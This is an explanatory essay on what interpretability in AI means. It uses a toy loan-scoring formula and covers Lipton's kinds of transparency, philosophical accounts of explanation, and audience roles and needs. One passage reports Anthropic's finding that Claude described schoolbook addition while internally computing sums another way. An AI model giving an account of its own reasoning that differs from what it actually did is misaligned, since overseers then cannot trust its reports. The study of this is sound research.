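# Interpretability in AI: who interprets, for what purpose, and with what kind of reasoning

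## What does it mean to interpret an AI model?

In artificial intelligence (AI), interpretability is how well a given person can understand a model for a given purpose. Research on the subject grew quickly, and in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found more than 20,000 related publications from the preceding five years. They define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people or put it in terms they understand. *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, similarly defines it as how well people can follow the way a system reaches its decisions. Neither definition specifies which people. Researchers still dispute whether the word refers to one property, several, or none.

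### What training leaves behind

An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs, such as a loan application or a question, into outputs, such as a score or a text. Its developers choose the general form of the calculation, which contains adjustable numbers called parameters, but they do not write the rules that connect inputs to outputs. Instead, they collect examples with known answers. A training procedure runs these examples through the program, measures how far each output is from the known answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The finished model consists of the form the developers chose and the final parameter values.

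A very small model fits on one line. Suppose a lender scores applications like this:

Score = 50 + 0.5 × income − debt − 10 × missed payments

Income is in thousands, from 0 to 70. Debt is a percentage of income, from 0 to 60, and missed payments are those of the last two years, from 0 to 5. The lender approves any application that scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, debt of 30 and one missed payment scores 50 + 20 − 30 − 10 = 30, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant is the affected person, someone the lender uses the model to make a decision about and who doesn't have to use the model themselves.

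The formula is invented, but formulas of this type are common. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted inputs. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO cites interpretability as a motive for this choice.

In a model this small, a reader can treat the numbers more or less as reasons. The 10 means that each missed payment subtracts ten points from the score. But a reader can still infer too much from a number. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The weight describes what the program does with an input, given its other inputs, and does not show that changing the input would change anything in the world.

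A large neural network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which combines numbers from earlier units and passes on a result. The language models behind chatbots are networks of this kind, with billions of parameters. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts them with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but nobody wrote the steps by which a language model summarises a financial document. Amodei describes the inside of such a model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attributes this difference to training, in which developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

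A billion numbers would be tedious but possible to interpret if each had one meaning. In Barez and colleagues' example, a readable neuron would be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and altering it would push the output towards or away from blue things. Some neurons come near this, but many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer, a condition researchers call polysemanticity. Amodei attributes this to networks spreading each concept over many neurons, which lets them express more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers at Anthropic extracted more than 30 million cleaner concepts from one mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more.

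Researchers disagree about how tangled a model's internal structures are. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in a 26,000-word blog post that researchers have been misreading structures that have their own logic. He cites a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats, and contends that it was detecting a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. One neuron in an old vision network is weak evidence for a claim about today's language models, but it does show that researchers can be wrong when they judge the things a neuron responds to as unrelated.

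### Why people want more than accurate outputs

A lender might argue that accurate scores are enough without an explanation, and sometimes they are. Doshi-Velez and Kim think an explanation is unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where people have studied a system so well in real use that they trust it despite its flaws. They mention machines that sort mail by postal code, which people use without asking for an explanation of each decision.

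They argue that the need for interpretability arises from incompleteness, meaning that people want something from the system that nobody has managed to specify in the training objective. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers tracking a missile may be unsure where it is, but they can estimate that uncertainty and include it in their calculations. A lender who wants "fair" decisions can't do this for a form of bias that nobody thought to look for.

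Lipton retells a medical case from Caruana and colleagues (2015) that shows how an accurate model can still be dangerous. A model that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. In the records, these patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less of the treatment that had kept their risk low. Testing the model's accuracy on the same records would not have revealed this problem, because the lower risk it predicted was correct for those patients.

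Barez and colleagues make the related point that two neural networks can give identical outputs on test cases while computing them in very different ways. Comparing those outputs will not show which network uses a method that carries over to new cases and which uses a shortcut that fails on them. This is one reason the developers of the most capable systems are uneasy. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that leading figures in the field admit they cannot fully control their AI because they do not fully understand it.

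Lenders also have a legal reason to interpret their models. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* that the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires lenders to be able to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a rejected consumer's credit score. A lender could not meet this requirement with an accurate score alone.

### Kinds of explanation

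An explanation is information offered to a person about why a model gives its outputs. If the lender writes to the applicant that the missed payment and the level of debt both lowered the score, the letter is an explanation. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the explanation from the interpretation, which is the understanding that someone gains from it. *GFGE* (2026), which sets out a framework for explanation methods, notes that interpretation can happen twice, first when an analyst interprets the model's behaviour before writing an account of it, and again when the recipient interprets that account. So the lender's letter could be accurate and still be misunderstood, for instance if the applicant took "level of debt" to mean the total owed, when the model uses debt as a share of income.

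A model is transparent to someone who can see and understand how it works inside. The loan model is transparent to anyone who has the formula and can do the sum on paper. If the lender keeps the formula secret, the same model is opaque to every applicant.

A post-hoc explanation is one that someone, or the model itself, produces after training, and it need not reveal how the model works inside. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's language model Claude was asked how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, and it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers also traced the computation inside the network and found parallel paths, one of which approximated the size of the sum while another determined its last digit. Claude's explanation describes a valid way to add, but the network had used a different one. Anthropic suggests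 that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do sums without any such guide.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs, for example, "every missed payment takes ten points off, whoever applies." A local explanation describes why a model gave one output, for example, "this application scored 30 because 50 + 20 − 30 − 10 is 30, and approval requires 50." Anyone with the loan model's formula can derive every local explanation of this sort by arithmetic, but nobody has a comparable global account of a large language model.

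Real credit data fall somewhere in between. FICO has released records of applications for home equity credit, with 23 items of information on each applicant. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, a software toolkit, fits a two-rule model to these records. The model predicts trouble if a combined risk rating is 75 or lower and the applicant has 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts, or if the rating is 72 or lower and the applicant has more than 17. It was right about 70% of the time on applicants outside its training data. Davis and colleagues, working with the same records, reached 74.75% with a neural network. A lender might or might not accept the loss of about five percentage points in accuracy to have a model that fits in one sentence.

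### Four people and one formula

Once the lender publishes the loan model, anyone can see all of it, and the arithmetic is easy. Four people who deal with this formula would still ask for different things.

The engineer who maintains the model wants to know whether its numbers are sound across thousands of applicants, of whom the refused applicant is only one. The engineer might check whether people with a missed payment default often enough to justify ten points, and whether the formula would still work in a region where incomes are lower. The AI Explainability 360 tutorial gives a move to a new region as one reason a data scientist wants to see how the whole model works before anyone uses it.

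The loan officer meets the applicant in person and has to judge whether a score of 30 is a sound guide in this case. The missed payment may have been a bank's error, which the formula can't account for. In the tutorial, the officer gets a few similar past applicants for comparison, while the weights and rules are left to the data scientist.

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why. Tomsett and colleagues observe that such applicants may be curious, or may want to challenge the decision or change it, and that their interests can conflict with the lender's. A lender may fear that applicants who understand the system too well will game it. This fear has some basis, since Lipton describes how borrowers can improve one ratio in their credit file by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Doing so makes them no more able to repay.

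A regulator wants to know whether the formula treats some groups worse than others when applied to everyone, and perhaps what it would do in a recession, when many incomes fall at once. Davis and colleagues propose stress tests to answer the second question.

These people also need different evidence. The applicant needs only the formula and the application to see where the 30 came from. The engineer needs records of who repaid and who did not to judge whether ten points is the right penalty, and the regulator needs to know which groups the applicants belong to. The formula contains neither, so full transparency about the model still leaves both of them with most of their work to do. Davis and colleagues met the same problem with real data and built separate tools: reasons for each prediction for loan companies, stress tests for regulators, suggested changes for applicants, and a few short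 rules for data scientists. They warn that a model one party can interpret may remain uninterpretable to another.

### Audience, purpose and reasoning

The question "Is the loan model interpretable?" therefore can't be answered as it stands. In *Why Interpretability*, an early talk, Doshi-Velez compared the wish for interpretability to a wish for "good predictions". Both are reasonable, but too vague to test until someone turns them into concrete needs. For interpretability, that means specifying who interprets the model, for what purpose, and with what kind of reasoning.

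1. **Audience:** who is to understand the model?
2. **Purpose:** what do they want to do with the understanding?
3. **Reasoning:** what kind of reasoning should the explanation let them carry out?

Specifying an interpretation's audience and purpose has become fairly common in recent work. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and for a purpose. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) urges researchers to state their intended audience and the decisions their work should support.

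Researchers less often ask separately what kind of reasoning interpretation involves. This question draws on Zhou and Danks (2020), who argue in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* that intelligibility does not belong to a model in isolation, and that people with different goals need different types of intelligibility, not just different amounts of detail.

The same audience can use different kinds of reasoning for the same purpose. The refused applicant who wants to contest the decision might check the lender's sum line by line, compare their own file with that of somebody the lender approved, or ask what the score would have been without the missed payment. Each of these requires different information about the same score of 30.

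## Is interpretability one property, several, or none?

Two people who disagree about whether a model is interpretable may mean different things by the word, or they may mean the same thing but set different thresholds for it. These disagreements have different remedies, so it helps to know which one researchers are having.

### Ambiguous, vague or merely unspecific

An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, while a vague word has one meaning with unclear borders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as an example of an ambiguous word and "bald" as an example of a vague one. Someone puzzled by "bat" has to choose one of its meanings. "Bald" requires a cut-off instead, because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

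Some words are both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), a paper on how large language models (LLMs) settle unclear terms, uses the example of "harmful". The word can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who settles on emotional harm still has to decide whether a particular case is bad enough to count.

A word can also have a clear meaning that leaves details open. "Aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without having two meanings. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a customer orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked or raw, and would be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant but not at the butcher's. "Filet mignon" means the same in both places, and the setting supplies the missing detail.

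If "interpretable" is ambiguous, researchers should separate its meanings and perhaps give each its own name. If it is vague, they should agree on a threshold. If it is only unspecific, they can keep the word and add the details each time, roughly as someone does by naming an audience, a purpose and a kind of reasoning.

### Lipton's argument that the word covers several ideas

In 2016 Lipton argued that interpretability is more than one concept. He had noticed that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that they might all share an unwritten definition, or that the term might be ill-defined, in which case claims about interpretable models only look scientific.

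To answer this question, Lipton compared why researchers wanted interpretability and what they thought produced it. Their motives ranged from trust to discovering causes, and some conflicted. Their methods also varied, from using models simple enough to read to adding pictures or captions to the outputs of models nobody could read. He concluded that the word refers to several distinct ideas, and added in a later magazine version that researchers would have to distinguish them before they could make progress.

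One property could be useful for many things, so people's different motives for wanting interpretability are weaker evidence than they seem that it is several properties. For example, "knife" does not have three meanings just because people buy knives to cook, carve wood and open parcels.

The evidence about methods is better, and the best of it is Lipton's remarks on human beings. People sometimes call human decision-makers interpretable because they can explain what they did. Yet nobody can follow the workings of a loan officer's brain, and the officer may decide by one process and explain the decision by another. So the officer is interpretable if the word means able to give reasons, but not if it means having a mechanism that others can follow. This is true even when the listener and the listener's purpose stay the same, so it is hard to attribute to missing detail. The word seems ambiguous,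 although its two meanings are more closely related than those of "bat", since both involve a person coming to understand something.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton also distinguished three kinds of transparency by what a person is supposed to understand: the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

A model is *simulatable* if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. The loan formula easily meets this test. Lipton argues that simulatability depends on a model's size, and that no type of model guarantees it. The invented models below illustrate this.

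| Model | Work to score one applicant | Size of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| The loan formula | 3 multiplications | 4 numbers |
| Linear model with 10,000 inputs | 10,000 multiplications | 10,001 numbers |
| Decision tree 20 questions deep | 20 yes-or-no questions | up to 1,048,576 endpoints |
| Neural network with 3 inputs and 2 hidden units | 8 multiplications | 11 numbers |

The large linear model is a weighted sum, like the loan formula, but at five seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost 14 hours to score one applicant. The small neural network would take about a minute. A decision tree sends each applicant down a single path of questions, so anyone can follow one case through the deep tree, but nobody could keep its million possible endpoints in mind. Lipton therefore thinks there may be two types of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other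 on the work needed for a single output.

*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. In the loan formula, for example, the 10 is the penalty for a missed payment. A linear model lacks this property if its inputs are anonymous or are complicated combinations of the raw data. The small network in the table might also lack it, because its two hidden units may not stand for anything a lender would recognise.

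*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, researchers can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data they have not seen. When Lipton wrote, they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks (those with many layers) and could not say in advance whether training would work on a new problem. He adds that humans have none of these three forms of transparency.

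Lipton accepts the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks when it refers to algorithmic transparency. For simulatability and decomposability, he thinks it depends on the case, because a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a deep network that works on nearly raw data. In his own work on clinical records, linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only by losing decomposability. Someone choosing between the two may therefore have to give up one kind of transparency to get another, which could not happen if transparency were a single property.

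Separating the meanings does not remove the vagueness. Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human thought confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. But three orders of magnitude is the difference between one minute and about 17 hours, so the 10,000-input model could fall within a reasonable time or exceed it, depending on the limit chosen.

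He recommends that anyone who claims a model is interpretable say which definition they mean. If they mean a form of transparency, they can show directly that the model has it. If they mean post-hoc explanation, they should state a clear objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

### One account of interpretation

In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher draw on the philosophy of science to try to give the word a single meaning. They blame the confusion on people treating "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. They begin with explanation because philosophers have been working on it for much longer than computer scientists have.

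They hold that any explanation has something to be explained, something that does the explaining, and a process that connects the two. They describe four established models of this process and apply each to a neural network that sorts breast scans by tissue density, a risk factor for cancer.

- A *deductive-nomological* explanation deduces an event from a law and some facts. A steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract iron and someone has brought a magnet close. For the network, the parameters serve as the law and the numbers in the scan as the facts, and the classification follows by calculation.
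- An *inductive-statistical* explanation cites a statistical law that makes the event more probable, as when a mutated BRCA1 gene helps explain a patient's breast cancer. In the network's case, the training procedure and training data explain why its classifications are probably accurate.
- A *causal-mechanical* explanation traces the causal processes that lead to an event and the points where they interact. Noise cancellation, for instance, happens when one sound wave meets its inverse. In the network, signals pass between units and change one another.
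- A *new mechanist* explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce a result, as biologists do for the building of proteins. The network's parts are its units and layers, and an account of what they do runs from the scan that goes in to the label that comes out.

Erasmus and his co-authors then argue that complexity does not stop any of these from being an explanation. Suppose someone deduces an event from one law, then replaces that law with a hundred more detailed laws that together imply it. The deduction becomes longer and harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. Similarly, the refused applicant's score of 30 follows from the loan formula and the application. If the lender switched to a network with a billion parameters, the new score would follow from those parameters and the application, though the derivation would be too long to read in practice.

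Complexity does damage understanding. According to a view in recent philosophy, understanding something requires having an explanation of it and also meeting a further condition that depends partly on the person. Philosophers disagree about this condition, and some describe it as "grasping" the explanation. An engineer may therefore understand an explanation that a radiologist or a patient does not.

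On this account, a person interprets an explanation by producing a more understandable one from it. For example, the loan formula reduces to a short rule for applicants with exactly one missed payment: the lender approves if half the income figure exceeds the debt figure by at least 10. The refused applicant's income figure is 20 and debt figure is 30. Erasmus and his co-authors would call the short rule a local interpretation, because it covers only some of the cases the original formula did.

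Some interpretations replace the original with an approximation, such as a decision tree trained to imitate a network's outputs. This works less well than people hope, because trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and cutting them down makes them less accurate. Other interpretations keep the content exactly the same but put it in a more familiar form, as a translation does for a reader who doesn't know the original language.

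### Objections to the single account

Philosophers who are pragmatists about explanation would object to the first step. They hold that an explanation has to suit its audience, or that it succeeds only if it produces understanding. On this view, a list of a billion parameters explains nothing to a patient, so Erasmus and his co-authors have not shown that networks are explainable.

They give three replies. First, anyone who explains a network can choose whichever of the four models suits the occasion, so the account allows for context without making it part of the definition of explanation. Second, pragmatists accept the basic structure of explanation and add conditions to it, so they could adapt the account of interpretation to their own view. Third, and most important in their view, separating explanation from understanding shows where the problem with complex models lies.

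They also point out that "no understanding without explanation" does not imply "no explanation without understanding". The logic is correct, but it won't persuade a pragmatist who already includes understanding in the meaning of "explanation". The remaining dispute is partly about that word, and both sides agree that the patient has been given nothing useful.

Other critics dispute the claim that the four models fit neural networks. In *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable AI), Páez argues that the claim is trivial if "explanation" refers to whatever causes produced the output, whether or not anyone knows them, and false if the claim is that people can always give a true description of those causes.

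One of his reasons is that nobody can verify which parameters a network is using, since many settings would produce equally accurate models. This seems mistaken for anyone who has the model's files, such as the developer, because they can read the finished model's parameters even if the training data doesn't single out one setting.

Páez's objection that a list of parameters is not a law is stronger. Carl Hempel, the philosopher behind the deductive-nomological model, required laws to be general, and a lender's model is one particular artefact. This weakens the deductive-nomological version but not the causal and mechanist versions. Páez adds that all four models explain single events, so they don't account for global explanations.

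The four models leave out unificationism, the view that to explain is to bring many phenomena under one account. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that on this view complexity can make an artificial neural network (ANN) less explainable. Erasmus and Brunet reply that networks are explainable in a way that should satisfy unificationists too.

In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) take a different view, calling the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". They argue that if networks were already explainable, computer scientists would not be working so hard to make them so. Moreover, these scientists usually want to understand a model, not interpret an explanation they already have.

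This objection fits some cases better than others. An applicant who receives the loan formula and asks the officer what it means has an explanation that needs interpreting. But a researcher looking at billions of parameters would hardly call them an explanation, even if the outputs follow from them.

Beisbart and Räz suggest treating "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms and defining both through understanding. They mean understanding a whole subject, which covers answers to many kinds of question, including some that do not ask for an explanation. Páez also recommends "understandable AI" as a better name for the field, and would judge understanding by how successfully a person uses the system.

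The critics and the people they criticise largely agree that understanding is what matters, and that it depends on the person. Erasmus and his co-authors say this, and add that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding which features of an explanation produce understanding. Their definition has a single form, but its results differ from person to person.

### Doing without a definition

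In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, Casper says he thinks the term has no fundamental importance to an engineer. He reports that he once drafted a definition of an interpretability tool and then stopped caring about any particular definition. He sees interpretability tools as interchangeable with other ways of describing, testing and debugging a model, and is willing to count even a plain accuracy score as an interpretability tool.

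He makes the case with a parable based on a real incident in 2015, when Google's image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher called Alice traces the neurons that seem responsible and publishes a detailed hypothesis. When somebody edits the model based on her hypothesis, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices how few Black people are in the training data and suggests retraining on more representative images, which mostly solves the problem.

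Casper chose the story's ending, so the story can show only that understanding a mechanism is sometimes a worse way to fix a problem. One reader pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. That supports Casper in a way, because it required even less understanding than Bob's fix. Another reader asked what AI safety research would *not* count as interpretability under such a broad notion, and Casper answered that he would consider most of it interchangeable with interpretability.

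His argument also depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants a model that works need not care whether the tool that helped is called an interpretability tool. A refused loan applicant wants to know why the lender said no, and retraining the model does not explain that. Beisbart and Räz make a related point against the philosopher Krishnan, who wants researchers to pursue the goals of interpretability without using the concept. They compare interpretability to money, which is worth having because it serves so many ends.

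### How people use the word now

Ten years after Lipton's paper, researchers still disagree about how to use the term "interpretability". The framework paper *GFGE* identifies three positions on how it relates to explainability. Some researchers think a model has to be interpretable before it can be explainable, others think explainable models are interpretable by default, and others use the two words interchangeably.

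Interviews show similar disagreement among people who work with these methods. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people in industry and universities who build or study software that handles human language (*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Seven said "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable. Ten said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and ten said that explainability concerns the model's outputs, regardless of how it works inside.

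Since seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two people must have both called the terms interchangeable and tied interpretability to the model's insides. They may have meant that the difference rarely matters in practice, or they may not have had a settled view.

Researchers' definitions varied more than practitioners' did. Fifteen people are too few to show how common any of these views is, and Dhaini and colleagues describe them inconsistently. Their list of participants has ten people from industry and five academics, while their discussion of limitations has nine and six. Still, the interviews show that experienced people use the same word to mean different things. Ten participants gave "interpretability" a meaning close to Lipton's transparency and narrower than the definition from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who require only that someone can explain the system to people.

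Most published research does not define its terms in a way that would settle this question. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, while 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

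The 11% is only approximate. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked a small sample of 25 answers from the language model by hand and disagreed with 12% of them, about the same as the share of papers with definitions. Errors at that rate would still not explain the gap between 11% and 77%. The researchers also acknowledge that a paper can define its goal clearly without mathematics, so the share of papers with no usable definition may be lower than 89%.

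They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who had used 40 different explanation methods. Respondents reported 16 techniques in the most popular family, feature attribution, which divides an output among the inputs. Nearly a quarter said they had not known which method to choose, and 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Some of this variety may reflect different tasks, but someone who has not decided what an explanation is for has little basis for choosing a method.

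*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a single definition of interpretability, based on a mathematical property called inference equivariance. Roughly, a model is interpretable to a person if that person, reasoning in their own terms, arrives at the same results as the model. The proposal aims to cover earlier informal definitions, including Miller's (2019), which defines interpretability as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Even if it succeeds, interpretability still depends on the person, so a model that is interpretable to an engineer may not be interpretable to an applicant.

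### What remains after fixing audience, purpose and reasoning

Suppose the lender stops calling the loan model "interpretable" and instead says that refused applicants can use the published formula to recompute their scores line by line, and so check the lender's arithmetic. Because this claim specifies an audience, a purpose and a kind of reasoning, it removes the ambiguity that Lipton identified. Readers would not mistake it for a claim about the training procedure or about captions added afterwards.

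The vagueness is now in the standard for success, which the lender has to make precise by saying how many applicants must succeed and how quickly. If the standard is nine out of ten within five minutes, a trial with real applicants can show whether the model meets it. Others may think the standard is too low, but they will be disagreeing about what the numbers should be.

Other purposes are harder to define. If the lender claims that applicants understand the model well enough to contest a decision, people can agree on the audience and the purpose and still disagree about how much understanding is enough. An applicant who can recalculate the score may not know whether ten points is a fair penalty for a missed payment. Replacing "interpretable" with "understand" doesn't make the claim much clearer until someone says what the applicant should be able to do.

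The three questions also don't directly cover what the person should understand. Páez separates explanations of a single output from explanations of a whole model, and Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. The purpose often determines which of these matters. An applicant checking a refusal needs to understand one score, while an engineer about to retrain the model in a new region needs to know how training behaves. But a regulator looking for unequal treatment could examine the formula, its outputs for thousands of applicants, or the way the lender trained it. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they are explaining as well as to whom, and specifying both makes a claim about interpretability safer.

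Researchers who agree on all of these details may still disagree about whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because they use rival tests and a method can pass one and fail another. Beisbart and Räz argue that people attach different importance to the various aspects of interpretability, but whether an explanation has dealt with a particular aspect is a matter of fact. This is a reason not to treat interpretability as just a matter of taste. For example, a refused applicant may not care whether training always leads to the same formula, but the engineer can still find out whether it does.

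## Who is supposed to understand the model?

An engineer can read the loan formula and predict how it will treat next month's applicants, but a refused applicant who has never worked with formulas might study it without learning why the lender said no. Calling the model interpretable is therefore not very informative unless we specify the reader. Tomsett and colleagues define interpretability relative to an agent, as the degree to which that agent gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and in whatever the system discloses about its inner workings. The agent is usually a person, though they allow for machines.

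Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that the recipient and the purpose help determine how much understanding is adequate, but that the recipient's preferences do not affect what is true. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. The applicant may find this explanation clear, but it is false, because even at an income of 70, the highest the formula accepts, the score would be 50 + 35 − 30 − 10 = 45, and approval requires 50.

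### Six roles around one medical system

Tomsett and colleagues describe six roles to identify who might need to understand a model, and apply them to several scenarios. In their medical scenario, a doctor enters a patient's data into a system, which suggests a diagnosis or possible treatments for the doctor to discuss with the patient.

| Role | What they do | In the medical scenario | What they may want to know |
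|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Own or build the system | The software company and the doctors and researchers who work with it | How to improve the system |
| Operators | Enter inputs and receive outputs | Medical staff | Whether they are giving it the right data |
| Executors | Make the decision | The doctor, the patient, or both | Whether the decision is a good one |
| Decision-subjects | Live with the decision | The patient | Why this decision, and how to challenge it |
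| Data-subjects | Supplied personal data for training | Other patients and people in medical studies | What the system does with their data |
| Examiners | Audit or investigate the system | A body such as the UK's General Medical Council | Whether the system and its past outputs meet the rules |

Some of these people need information that others would be unlikely to ask for. A former patient who wants the company to delete their record may first want to know whether deletion would change the model. A neural network keeps the parameters it learned from the record until someone retrains it, whereas a model that compares each new patient with stored cases changes as soon as the record is deleted. An examiner who investigates an old decision needs the explanation the doctor saw at the time, so the company has to store its explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly, which can be expensive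 if the model keeps learning.

Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is. The doctor chooses which treatments to offer, partly on the system's advice, and answers to the General Medical Council for that choice. But the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child, ultimately decides whether to have the treatment. They list both doctor and patient as executors and call the question debatable. The answer has practical consequences because they think transparency matters little to an executor who does not also operate the system, and the doctor operates it but the patient does not.

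The loan scenario has a similar difficulty. Tomsett and colleagues class the staff who meet applicants as operators and the senior staff who set the lending rules as executors. A loan officer who is only allowed to read out the result needs to know little more than how to enter the application correctly. If the bank lets the officer overrule a score of 30 because of a bank's error, the officer is also making the decision and needs to know how much of the score came from the missed payment.

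There is some evidence that people in different roles want different things from explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes workshops and a pilot study in which clinicians valued explanations of single cases, especially when these agreed with their medical knowledge. Regulators showed little interest in why a model had reached a particular decision. They mainly wanted to be sure that clinicians could use the explanations safely.

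### Why a role is not enough

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that a person's role doesn't determine what they know or want. A doctor and a patient can both be executors, though only the doctor has medical training. An auditor may want as much detail as a developer but know much less about machine learning. People's needs also change as they get used to a model, even if their role stays the same.

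Tomsett and colleagues offered their roles as a first draft and allowed one person to hold several. This partly answers the objection, since the patient is also a decision-subject and the doctor is not. But the roles still don't distinguish between two patients with different medical knowledge, such as a retired nurse and someone with no medical training.

Designers can also know a user's role and still be wrong about what that user wants. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes developers who built a system to predict an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from video. They assumed that clinicians wanted technical explanations of how it worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare the prediction with their own judgement. The developers therefore produced a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch, so that a clinician could rewatch the parts where the predicted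 risk was high. This is a single case, but the developers made the wrong assumption even though they knew their users were clinicians.

Suresh and colleagues also reject sorting people from novice to expert, because a single scale of AI expertise would miss relevant knowledge gained elsewhere. For example, medical staff who asked for a basic introduction to AI could still reason from their experience with other clinical technology that an AI's output would sometimes be wrong.

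### Separating what people know from what they want

Suresh and colleagues describe a person's knowledge separately from their needs. They divide knowledge into three types. *Formal* knowledge comes from theory and textbooks, *instrumental* knowledge from using tools, and *personal* knowledge from experience. Each type can concern machine learning, the subject the data are about, or the physical and social setting, which they call the "milieu". A loan applicant may know no machine learning but still know from experience how banks treat people in their neighbourhood.

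They then looked for these kinds of knowledge in 58 papers on interpretability. At least two of the researchers coded each paper and settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows how many papers mention people with each kind of knowledge, and a paper can count more than once.

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 15 | 23 | 2 |
| Subject of the data | 19 | 17 | 12 |
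| Milieu | 4 | 10 | 13 |

Interpretability needs fall into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it. The second has seven objectives, such as improving the model or contesting a decision, and the third has five immediate tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, a doctor might check a prediction's reliability before acting on it, and a patient might check it to dispute the prediction.

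Of the 58 papers, 21 discussed debugging or improving a model, and 21 justifying actions based on its output. Only seven discussed contesting a decision, and six finding out how a system uses one's data. Most papers on these last two topics made legal arguments that people have these needs, but did not build anything to meet them.

These counts probably make the field look better than it is, because Suresh and colleagues left out papers that proposed a new technique without discussing its users. The framework fits the papers well, but this is weak evidence for it because its designers had drawn on the same literature. They did not test whether people with different kinds of knowledge understand explanations differently. Some needs didn't fit the framework, such as persuasion, which they set aside because it is something a company wants from its users.

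The framework is most useful for choosing whom to study. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors in an experiment because they have much of the same formal knowledge. People who have never had trouble borrowing money would be poor substitutes for refused loan applicants, even if the two groups had similar education.

### Two audiences, three robots

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared people with and without a background in AI. The AI group was 96 students on an undergraduate AI course in the United States. The other group was 83 American online workers who said they knew nothing about programming or AI and had never taken an AI class. The groups were similar in age and education level.

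Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos of three robots that made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them:

- One gave reasons in ordinary language, for instance that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders.
- One only announced its action, such as "I will stand still."
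- One displayed five unlabelled numbers. These were the program's estimates of the future reward from each available move, but nobody told the participants so.

They then ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure. They explained every ranking in writing.

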